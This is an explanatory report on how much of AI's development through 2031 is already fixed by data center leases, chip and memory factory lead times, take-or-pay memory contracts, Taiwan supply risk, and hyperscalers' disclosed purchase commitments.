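# How much of the next five years of AI is already locked in

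## What does it mean for the future of AI to be locked in?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized processors that need a lot of power and cooling. Processors, buildings and power lines take from a few months to about five years to order and build, so companies commit money to them well before anyone knows which models they will run. As of December 2026, some of these commitments extend past 2031. Decisions people have already made therefore determine part of what AI will be like at the end of 2031, and that part is usually called "locked in". But people use the phrase loosely, for anything from a finished building to something a chief executive hopes to do.

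A project in Ohio shows the difficulty. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on PORTS-Pike, a data center campus on the grounds of a former uranium plant. SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own it. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus will run only systems from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors. SB Energy has also bought the turbines for the first phase of a $33 billion gas power plant, one of its executives told a reporter on August 27 (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Massive OH Project Has Its Turbines; Changes the Utica Gas Math*). OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to rely largely on the existing equipment of the utility AEP, so the turbines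 matter for the years after the opening.

What will happen inside the buildings is not yet locked in. The models that will run there in 2028 probably do not exist yet, nobody can know who will use them or for what, and lawmakers still have time to write the rules.

A feature of AI is locked in to the degree that people have committed themselves to it. It is fully locked in when changing it before the end of 2031 is physically impossible, or would harm those responsible far more than letting it happen. To judge how locked in a feature is, it helps to ask how much the parties have signed or built, how far ahead the commitment reaches, who could undo it, and what they would lose by undoing it.

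In Ohio, the parties have signed contracts for much more than they have built. The lease runs far beyond 2031, but its later phases are less certain because they depend on new power lines, permits and environmental reviews, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing*. OpenAI could also abandon the lease or run out of money. It pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, so an early exit might cost it fairly little.

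Much of the cost could fall on Nvidia instead. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover a shortfall in the site's value of up to $105 billion if OpenAI drops the lease, no other tenant turns up and SB Energy has to sell. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes this as a contingent guarantee of the site's value, which is different from a plan to spend the money. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings enter service between 2028 and 2030, according to Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*. Nvidia justifies the risk by arguing that another of its customers could move in. OpenAI's tenancy is therefore easier to undo than the use of the site for AI on Nvidia hardware.

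Companies often place firm orders for equipment before they have firm customers for it. In August 2026 the Ohio boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox signed an agreement with Siemens Energy for 20 steam turbine sets, enough for one gigawatt of data center power, without having announced customers for all of them, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Akron's B&W Buys 1 GW of Turbines for Gas-Fired Data Centers* (2026).

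Most statements about AI in 2030 describe something weaker than lock-in. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has announced that the company plans to build tens of gigawatts of data centers (Quartz, 2026), but he can shrink the plan by announcing a smaller one. A forecast is even less binding. The research group Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the growth of OpenAI's computing stock pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for longer construction times. An outcome can also be likely without anyone having committed to it. The first chips at the Ohio campus will probably be replaced with newer ones, since Nvidia presents the site as one to upgrade with each generation, but that choice is years away.

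Contracts come closer than plans to locking something in, but how binding they are depends on their wording. A company can still change its plan for next year's capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for goods or services that the seller has not yet delivered. The strictest version is take-or-pay, under which the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. Even a construction site is weaker evidence than it seems, as Epoch AI noted when OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its campus in Abilene, Texas.

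### From money to a released model

Two kinds of company place most of the large orders. Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud and data center companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Google is both. Lead time is the time between ordering something and having it in use. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates cover lead times for much of the supply chain, though the group says it is vague when a lead time starts and ends. For example, a factory produces its first chips well before it reaches full output.

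The chain begins in chip factories, or fabs. They make AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are used to train and run AI models. Analysts count these different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimated that a new cutting-edge fab has a lead time of four to five years. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including a 12-to-18-month wait for machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML.

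An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. HBM comes from broadly similar factories, so as a first guess, an expansion takes two years and a new plant takes longer. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, calls its version CoWoS. One to two years for a new packaging line seems reasonable, but this is only an assumption.

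Server makers mount the finished units in racks. Epoch AI estimated that a buyer of tens of thousands of chips would wait about half a year. The wait is that short only because someone else paid to build the fab years earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that building a data center takes one to two years, or one to three if it draws more than a gigawatt. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets. After the roof is on, Epoch AI allows another 150 days by default for fitting out the interior and installing racks and network. Some builders go much faster, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

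Getting power is now the slowest step for many American sites. The average wait between asking a utility for power and receiving it is four years, according to a 2026 report by the property firm JLL, cited in Electrical Contractor. In 2022 it was 12 to 18 months. A developer can build its own power plant instead. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that a very large one would take two to three years, but turbines are scarce. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that strong demand has led GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power to expand production and has brought the Italian maker Ansaldo back to the US market.

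Data center capacity is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. A capacity figure can cover the chips and servers alone or the whole site, including cooling, and press reports mix up the two. PORTS-Pike is an 8 GW campus when measured by its computing equipment. The "10-gigawatt" headlines refer to the new power supply SB Energy plans for it.

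Once the hardware works, a developer can start a training run, the computation that produces a model. It consists of pretraining on large data sets and then post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behavior. A run typically takes weeks to months, and testing and release take perhaps as long again. After that, the hardware does inference, which means running the finished model to answer users or do work. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but not an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters and keep them. Researchers often describe what a model can do by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

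So the steps that determine what a model is like have the shortest lead times. A developer can decide the character of a 2031 model in 2031, but somebody has to request the data center's power connection in 2027.

### Floor and ceiling

How much can still change in a given year is the gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what will exist if companies keep their existing commitments and make no new ones. The ceiling is the most that could exist, given how long factories, equipment and power take to build. Subtracting these lead times from the end of 2027 and the end of 2031 gives the latest date when each decision could still affect what exists by then.

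| Link | Rough lead time | Decide by, for use at the end of 2027 | Decide by, for use at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years | End of 2022 to end of 2023 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 |
| New US grid connection | 4 years | End of 2023 | End of 2027 |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Upgrade of an existing fab | 2 years | End of 2025 | End of 2029 |
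| Data center | 1–2 years | End of 2025 to end of 2026 | End of 2029 to end of 2030 |
| Chip purchase | 6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2031 |

Almost every date for 2027 has passed. A company that decides today to double its computing power by next December can still buy chips, but only from existing fabs and for buildings that already have power or soon will, so the ceiling is not far above the floor. Every date for 2031 is still ahead, though the date for a new fab is arriving now. In practice, that date is slightly earlier than the table shows, because the chips also have to be packaged and installed. The ceiling for 2031 includes factories and power plants that nobody has ordered yet, while the floor includes only the commitments that extend to that year.

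Cost widens the gap because most of the money goes to hardware, which developers can order late. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. On those figures the first 800 megawatts in Ohio would cost about $35 billion, including about $24 billion for hardware with a lead time of perhaps half a year. A developer that stops before ordering the hardware avoids about two-thirds of the total cost. Most projects for 2027 are past that point, while most projects for 2031 are not. Epoch AI also expects investors to expand in steps and check the returns on each step before paying for the next, which would keep the floor for distant years low.

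Neither the floor nor the ceiling is a strict limit. A bankruptcy or a war could push the real figure below the floor. The ceiling is based on typical lead times, and xAI has beaten those by a wide margin.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The distant years are thus the easiest to change, but people know the least about them. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to foresee them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

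*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today the effects are plain, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment. A gigawatt data center has a long lead time, large units, high capital cost and a dependence on special infrastructure, all of which Genus and Stirling count among the signs of an inflexible technology.

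Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, and something similar seems to be happening with AI in 2026. Planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting growth in demand seems to prove the planners right.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions whose mistakes people can notice quickly and repair cheaply. For AI hardware, this can mean paying early for an option that may never be needed. One example is a hardware-enabled mechanism, which lets outsiders verify or limit how or where a chip or server is used. Designers have to build in many such mechanisms before production, when the case for them is still uncertain.

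Croy objects that this advice undercuts itself, because flexibility costs money, and if nobody can predict anything about a new technology, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth buying. This seems right, but the objection is weaker here because people can predict some things, such as when a building will open and how much power it will draw, far better than others.

The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, cites civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power as dangerous technologies that societies have managed well, partly because competent organizations run a limited number of facilities with several layers of safety. It counts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases. AI belongs in both groups, because its largest data centers are few and conspicuous but the uses of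 its models are many and hard to see. Hardware is therefore the more promising place for control, though the time to decide how to control it will also run out sooner.

### Path dependence

Economists have studied how a technology can become hard to leave even when no contract holds anyone to it. A process is path-dependent if events long past, including accidents, can strongly influence where it ends up. The classic case is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Typists learned the layout of an early typewriter, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and each choice made the next one more likely. David named three causes: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system got cheaper to use as it spread, and people could not easily undo their training. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) adds that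 small inducements stop working once a technology is far enough ahead, just as a modest payment would not persuade one driver to switch to the other side of the road. Nvidia makes a similar point about its own position, arguing that customers can easily take over one another's systems because so much software and so many developers already depend on them.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists infer too much from such stories. A path can be costly to leave and still be the best one available. It can also turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. They see an error that could have been remedied only where people could have recognized and reached a better alternative but did not. Likewise, a half-built data center campus that costs more to abandon than to finish may be well worth finishing. But Liebowitz and Margolis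 count the benefits and costs to society as a whole, whereas a lease or a chip order holds because of what breaking it would cost the companies that signed it. A commitment can therefore be very expensive for those companies to break even when breaking it would benefit everyone else.

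## How much AI chip production through 2031 is already determined?

Chip factories have the longest lead times in the AI supply chain, so anything already settled about AI in 2031 should be easiest to find there. Chipmakers have finished, or are now equipping, almost all the factories that will produce AI chips in 2027, and they have sold most of that year's memory. For 2031, they have chosen many sites and started some buildings, but they have not yet decided how many machines to install.

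### Three bottlenecks

AI chips are made on thin discs of silicon called wafers, each of which yields dozens of processors. Machines build the circuits layer by layer in a clean room, where the air is almost free of dust. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern with light and are made only by ASML. Production of processors, or logic chips, can therefore grow only as fast as companies add clean rooms and obtain machines. Manufacturers label each generation of the process in nanometers, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Leading AI chips used the 5- and 3-nanometer generations in 2025, and TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometers at the end of that year.

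How long it takes to expand chip production depends on where one starts counting. TSMC said in April 2026 that building a fab takes two to three years, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave a figure of five to seven years for A14, a 1.4-nanometer process due to enter volume production in 2028 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The longer figure includes developing the process. A new fab for an existing process doesn't require that step, but it still needs time after opening to reach full output, which may be why Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years falls in between.

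In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80% of it for advanced processes. In October, it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). At that time it had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide and expected to more than double its annual 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October call.

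TSMC said in October that the supply of chipmaking equipment was also tight, but that it had secured what it needs by planning early with suppliers. An analyst on the July call said ASML had announced it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. Fabs still have to install and tune each machine, so that expansion can add little to chip output before late 2028.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the second bottleneck. It consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked 8 or 12 high, so it competes for clean rooms with the memory used in phones, PCs and servers. A Samsung executive said in July 2026 that a new memory fab takes more than three years to start producing, so the company expected no large increase in supply before 2028 (董, *三星电话会*). SK hynix will have its newest HBM plant, M15X in Cheongju, South Korea, at full capacity by the end of 2026. The company argues that more factories will not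 bring a proportional increase in memory, because HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory and finer processes no longer add as much output as they used to (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

TSMC does not publish its capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging technology, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects estimates from industry analysts. The growth column below compares the midpoints of the estimated ranges.

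| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, much faster than anyone can build fabs. It was still too little in July 2026, when Wei told analysts that "packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

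### Which bottleneck mattered most in 2025

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how much of the world's supply of each component went into AI chips. Epoch started with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon shipped, which it had inferred mostly from revenue. It moved these figures back by two to four months, because a chip uses factory capacity well before it is sold, and added the unsold chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then calculated the total use of each component from these chip counts, the size of each processor, the memory it needs and the share of units that fail in production.

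The researchers estimated the supply of each component differently. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nanometers, then scaled the result up to a world total by assuming that TSMC has about 90% of global capacity. For HBM, they used Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025, and for packaging, the analysts' figures above. Since nearly every input was uncertain, they gave each one a range, repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges, and reported the median result.

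The four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip production that year more than advanced logic did.

The exact percentages are uncertain because few of the inputs come from the manufacturers. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer output, for instance, are 4 to 13% higher than those of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. But errors of that size cannot explain the gap between logic and packaging. The logic estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about seven for logic to have been as scarce as packaging.

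If AI chips use only 12% of advanced logic, their production could in principle grow about eightfold without any new logic fabs, by taking all the wafers now used for phones, PCs and other products. This kind of displacement explains how AI chip output can grow so much faster than the industry. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. But TSMC is converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work, and Epoch AI estimates that its output of 3-nanometer wafers rose by 64% between the first and last quarters of 2025. Memory makers can also switch ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM. These shifts already affect buyers of consumer electronics. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting the consumer and price-sensitive parts of the market.

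AI chips probably have much less left to displace than the eightfold figure suggests. The 12% counts only AI chips, but data centers also need ordinary processors and networking chips, which are often made on the same lines. Wei expects AI agents to increase demand for both. In the third quarter of 2026, 68% of TSMC's revenue came from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, server processors and PCs, and 21% came from smartphones. Shifting half of the smartphone business to high-performance computing would increase the latter by only about 15%. By comparison, the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, though part of that growth comes from better designs and needs no extra wafers.

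### Paying for memory years in advance

Memory used to be a boom-and-bust business in which customers bought what they needed at the going price. In 2026 they began signing multi-year contracts. By June, Micron had 16 take-or-pay agreements running from 2026 through 2030, and customers who back out do not get their money back (Fortune, 2026). By September 30 it had 26, with about $150 billion in undelivered orders, according to 鲍's *美光电话会*. Some now extend to 2031.

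The customers have backed these agreements with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. Micron can count on that amount, which is about a fifth of the value of the undelivered orders. A solvent customer that quits would lose its deposit and still owe for the minimum volumes, but a bankrupt one might pay little beyond the deposit, since Micron would have to claim the rest alongside other creditors.

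SK hynix and Samsung, the two Korean makers, have similar contracts. SK hynix has signed with 14 major customers for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The contracts usually last five years, let prices move within an agreed range and require deposits, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company also says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders it is still negotiating.

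Samsung had signed long-term memory contracts with 10 large customers by October 29 and was in talks with 10 more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. It has sold all the HBM it can make in 2027. The often-quoted figure of 60 to 70% of capacity under long-term contract is Samsung's target for 2030.

| Maker and date | Signed | Target, forecast or negotiation |
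|---|---|---|
| Micron, September 30, 2026 | 26 agreements, about $150 billion undelivered; customers have committed to over 75% of 2027 output | At least 35% of revenue through 2030 to come from these agreements |
| SK hynix, October 28, 2026 | 14 customers; over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | "Sold out" through 2029 |
| Samsung, October 29, 2026 | 10 customers; all 2027 HBM | 60–70% of 2030 capacity |

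Not all of this memory is for AI. Nine of the first 16 customers to sign with Micron were smaller automotive suppliers, and Samsung is also signing phone and network equipment makers. The contracts don't add fab capacity themselves, but they make it less risky to build more. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second, with most of the increase going into new buildings. Its chief financial officer justified the spending by citing the demand that the agreements guarantee. Customers who wanted to secure their supply for 2028 have therefore helped pay for factories that will still be running in 2031.

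A slump would probably not stop production at existing factories. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter that ended in early September 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). At that margin, prices could fall by four-fifths and still cover the cost of making the memory. Memory makers would cancel new factories long before they stopped existing production lines, so a slump would reduce supply far more in 2030 than in 2027.

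### Can supply grow faster than the makers expect?

These lead times may be overestimates. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, which is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, compared with the two to three years the company quoted in April. Its second Arizona fab is also slightly ahead of schedule.

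Some customers also plan to use HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, so that they can equip more AI chips with the same amount of memory. SK hynix attributes this to the shortage. TSMC no longer has to do all the packaging, because Intel offers an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB-T. Wei welcomed it in July, since chips packaged by competitors can still contain TSMC processors. Epoch AI's study suggests that packaging and HBM were in shortest supply in 2025. If packaging is the scarcest step, outside packaging firms can raise AI chip output without any new logic fab.

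New logic manufacturers will have a harder time. Samsung expects its 2-nanometer orders to more than double in 2026 and has begun moving machines into its first fab in Taylor, Texas. Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, is in talks with TSMC about using its capacity, though TSMC insists on operating any shared plant itself. Asked about such rivals, Wei says there are no shortcuts. A customer that changes manufacturers has to learn the new process, run test chips and wait for capacity, which together take about five years. The Tainan fab is consistent with this, because TSMC is adding it to a cluster where it already makes the same generation of chips, and may have begun preparing before the announcement.

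Memory is the better argument against a quick expansion. Extra packaging lines are useless without HBM to put in the packages, and new memory fabs take more than three years. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but memory makers benefit from saying so, because fear of a shortage keeps prices high and persuades customers to sign contracts. They may also overestimate demand. SK hynix reports requests for more than twice what it can supply, but customers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei made the same point about TSMC's customers, saying that each sincerely reports its needs but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC checks data center construction sites to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

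The optimists seem right about packaging and new fabs on existing sites, both of which can add capacity within two years. They are probably wrong about memory before 2028. Faster building would therefore barely raise maximum chip production in 2027, but it could raise the 2029 maximum well above current plans.

### From 2027 to 2031

The dates that the makers have given for their next factories show how quickly certainty declines.

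| Factory | Product | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | HBM | Running, still expanding | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| TSMC, Tainan | 3-nanometer logic | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 3-nanometer logic | Built, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, additional Tainan fab | 3-nanometer logic | Just announced | First half of 2028 |
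| TSMC, second fab in Japan | 3-nanometer logic | On schedule | 2028 |
| Samsung, Taylor | Logic | Clean room running, machines going in | No date given |
| Samsung, further fabs | Logic | Under consideration | No site or date |
| TSMC, at least four more Arizona fabs | Logic and packaging | Announced in July | No date given |

AI chip production in 2027 is close to fixed. Even if TSMC added no packaging capacity after December 2026, it could package about 1.2 million wafers in 2027, compared with roughly 1 million in 2026 and 600,000 in 2025, based on the midpoints of analysts' estimates. This is a reasonable floor, although chips are getting larger, so fewer fit on a wafer. The ceiling depends mainly on HBM supply. Samsung has sold its 2027 supply, SK hynix has settled volumes and prices for the year, and Micron has found buyers for most of its own. The new Arizona fab will add little to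 2027 production, because a processor finished there in the autumn still needs about ten weeks of packaging, assembly and testing before sale.

Chip makers have set limits on production for 2028 and 2029 but not the exact amount. Fabs now under construction cap logic and memory output, and signed contracts make it likely that SK hynix will sell at least half of its 2028 capacity. Within these limits, output depends heavily on when the makers install machines. According to 권 and 박, SK hynix intends to finish the shells of its new fabs in Yongin and Cheongju early, then open the clean rooms in stages and bring in machines as demand requires. So the company has committed to the shells, which take the longest, but can still decide when to add the rest. Leaving an unfinished clean room empty costs it relatively little, and in a boom it can fill the space much faster than a competitor can put up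 a building.

Production in 2030 and 2031 is mostly undetermined, at least in how high it could go. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market. Morningstar suspects that TSMC is keeping the dates vague in case the AI build-out slows for a while. TSMC also hasn't published a capex figure for any year after 2026. It has said only that its total for 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than for the previous three years. Analysts expected an average of $75 billion for 2027, according to 张, but TSMC has not committed to spending that amount.

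Companies are already running out of time to add some chip capacity for 2030. If a new memory fab takes more than three years to produce its first chips, it must already be under construction to supply chips throughout 2030. SK hynix's first Yongin fab and Micron's new buildings can meet that deadline, but a memory fab approved in mid-2027 would produce its first chips in the second half of 2030 at the earliest. Construction of a logic fab on a new site has to start by about the end of 2027 for the fab to produce chips in 2030, and earlier for it to reach full output that year. TSMC can probably wait until 2028 to decide on additions to its existing clusters.

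### A blockade or war over Taiwan

All of these dates assume that factories in Taiwan keep working. A war or a Chinese blockade would stop them, and no contract could replace the lost chips. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below (Epoch AI's range is 85 to 95%). Taiwan's share is a little lower because TSMC also has plants abroad.

By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures, losing TSMC in the last quarter of 2025 would have removed about 976,000 of the 1,085,000 wafers made worldwide at 3 and 5 nanometers, leaving about 110,000. The four big designers of AI chips used around 100,000 per quarter that year. Other manufacturers could not have met that demand, even though they made enough wafers, because the designs work only with TSMC's processes and moving them to another manufacturer takes years.

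Packaging is even more exposed, since nearly all high-end AI chips use CoWoS. At the capacity expected for the end of 2026, a six-month halt would prevent about 600,000 wafers from being packaged, which equals the world's capacity for all of 2025. HBM plants in South Korea could keep running, but there would be few processors to attach their memory to.

The length of the loss would depend on whether the fabs survived. After a short blockade, they could restart once fuel and materials arrived, perhaps within months. If they were destroyed, rebuilding them would take at least two to three years, the time TSMC needs for a single fab, and probably far longer, because ASML would have to replace many years' worth of machines. Their destruction in 2027 would reduce AI chip production for most of the period to 2031. Chips already in data centers would still work, so the world's computing power would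 stagnate or slowly shrink as they wore out.

TSMC's expansion abroad will reduce this risk only slowly. As of October 2026, it planned another 13 advanced logic and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan. An Arizona fab would be of little help in a blockade if it had to send its wafers to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona includes packaging plants as well as logic fabs, but the company has not said when they will open.

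## How binding are the contracts for data centers and computing power?

Chipmakers are expanding because a handful of companies have promised to buy their chips and rent data centers to house them. These promises total well over a trillion dollars, but they cover much more of 2027 than of 2030. A company can pay to get out of most of them, and the price depends mainly on whether someone else wants the capacity.

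### Six kinds of promise

Companies and newspapers use the word "commitment" for at least six kinds of agreement. The table lists them from the easiest to leave to the hardest.

| Agreement | What the buyer promises | Usual cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | To negotiate a contract along agreed lines | Little or nothing |
| Reservation | To hold a place in a queue, usually with a deposit | The deposit |
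| Open purchase order | To buy goods it has ordered but not received | Often little before production starts |
| Non-cancelable purchase commitment | To buy a fixed amount | The price, less what the seller gets from another buyer |
| Take-or-pay capacity | To pay for a minimum amount, used or not | The remaining minimum payments or a termination fee |
| Lease not yet commenced | To rent a building for years once it is ready | The remaining rent, less what a new tenant pays, and sometimes a guarantee of the building's value |

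This order is only a rule of thumb, since a contract's terms matter more than its name. A reservation with a very large deposit can bind a company more than a lease on a small building.

Even a "non-cancelable" contract rarely forces a company to take delivery. Under US law, a buyer that backs out of a contract for goods generally owes the seller roughly the contract price minus what the goods sell for elsewhere. Suppose a company backs out of a $1 billion contract for servers. If other buyers are waiting for them, the seller can still get $1 billion, so the company owes almost nothing. If demand has collapsed and the servers sell for $300 million, the company owes about $700 million. Backing out therefore costs the most in a slump, which is when more buyers want to do it.

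Google's parent company, Alphabet, buys some of its energy under stricter take-or-pay contracts. In its quarterly report for June 30, Alphabet (2026) said its energy agreements last two to 26 years, with obligations until 2054 and "substantive termination fees".

Sellers have obligations too. A buyer owes nothing for equipment that never arrives, and a tenant can often end a lease if the building is very late. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) points out that companies keep their commitments to buy or lease off their balance sheets until the other side delivers.

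### What three companies reported for September 2026

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each disclosed their commitments as of September 30, 2026 in a Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that listed US companies file with the securities regulator. Microsoft did not give a total for its purchase commitments in its 10-Q for the same quarter.

| Company | Purchase commitments | What the figure covers | Leases not yet commenced |
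|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | Supply agreements, open purchase orders, energy, content licenses | $130.5 billion |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | Non-cancelable contracts for cloud computing, servers, energy and consumer hardware | $355.7 billion |
| Amazon | $159.6 billion | Property and equipment only | $164.9 billion |

Sean took these figures from the filings. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same totals for Alphabet, and *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) confirms Meta's $454.5 billion.

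The companies count purchase commitments differently, so the combined total of about $1.5 trillion means little. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, which make up most of the $122.3 billion it owes outside its multi-year contracts. Amazon excludes such orders because it can generally cancel them. Amazon also reports $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software separately, whereas Alphabet includes energy and content in its main figure. Meta's total includes headsets and other devices that have little to do with data centers.

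The companies also count flexible contracts differently. When the price or quantity can vary, Meta and Amazon count only the minimum. Alphabet did the same in June, but its September note uses the maximum the contract allows, according to Sean. This change in method may account for part of the increase in Alphabet's total from $811.0 billion in June to $924.4 billion in September.

A combined total would also count some hardware twice. Meta rents computing power from cloud companies, which have to order servers to supply it. Both the cloud companies' server orders and Meta's rent then count as commitments.

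Headlines often add firm and conditional commitments together. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion. Meta's purchase commitments and leases come to $810 billion. The other $15 billion or so matches a five-year promise to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity. That promise shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to someone else, so Meta may never have to pay that money.

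The totals are growing fast. Meta's non-cancelable commitments almost doubled in six months. They reached $237.7 billion on March 31, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report. A minimum calculated from today's contracts will therefore probably be too low within a quarter or two, at least while the boom lasts.

### Renting buildings that do not exist yet

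A tenant records a lease as a liability only when the building is ready for use. Until then, the future rent appears in the notes to the tenant's accounts. Murugaboopathy, a Reuters reporter, added up this rent in August 2026 and found about $1.09 trillion at five companies, nearly four times the lease liabilities on their balance sheets. Microsoft had the most at $329.1 billion, followed by Meta at $279.0 billion, Oracle at $260 billion, Amazon at $137.2 billion and Alphabet at $85.2 billion. The total excludes another $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July, which put it ahead of Microsoft.

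This sum is more meaningful than a sum of purchase commitments because all five companies report the same kind of contract under the same accounting rule. Amazon's share is the least comparable because it includes warehouses, offices and aircraft. The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of such leases at the end of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*). Meta, Amazon and Alphabet added about $150 billion more between the accounts Reuters used and September 30.

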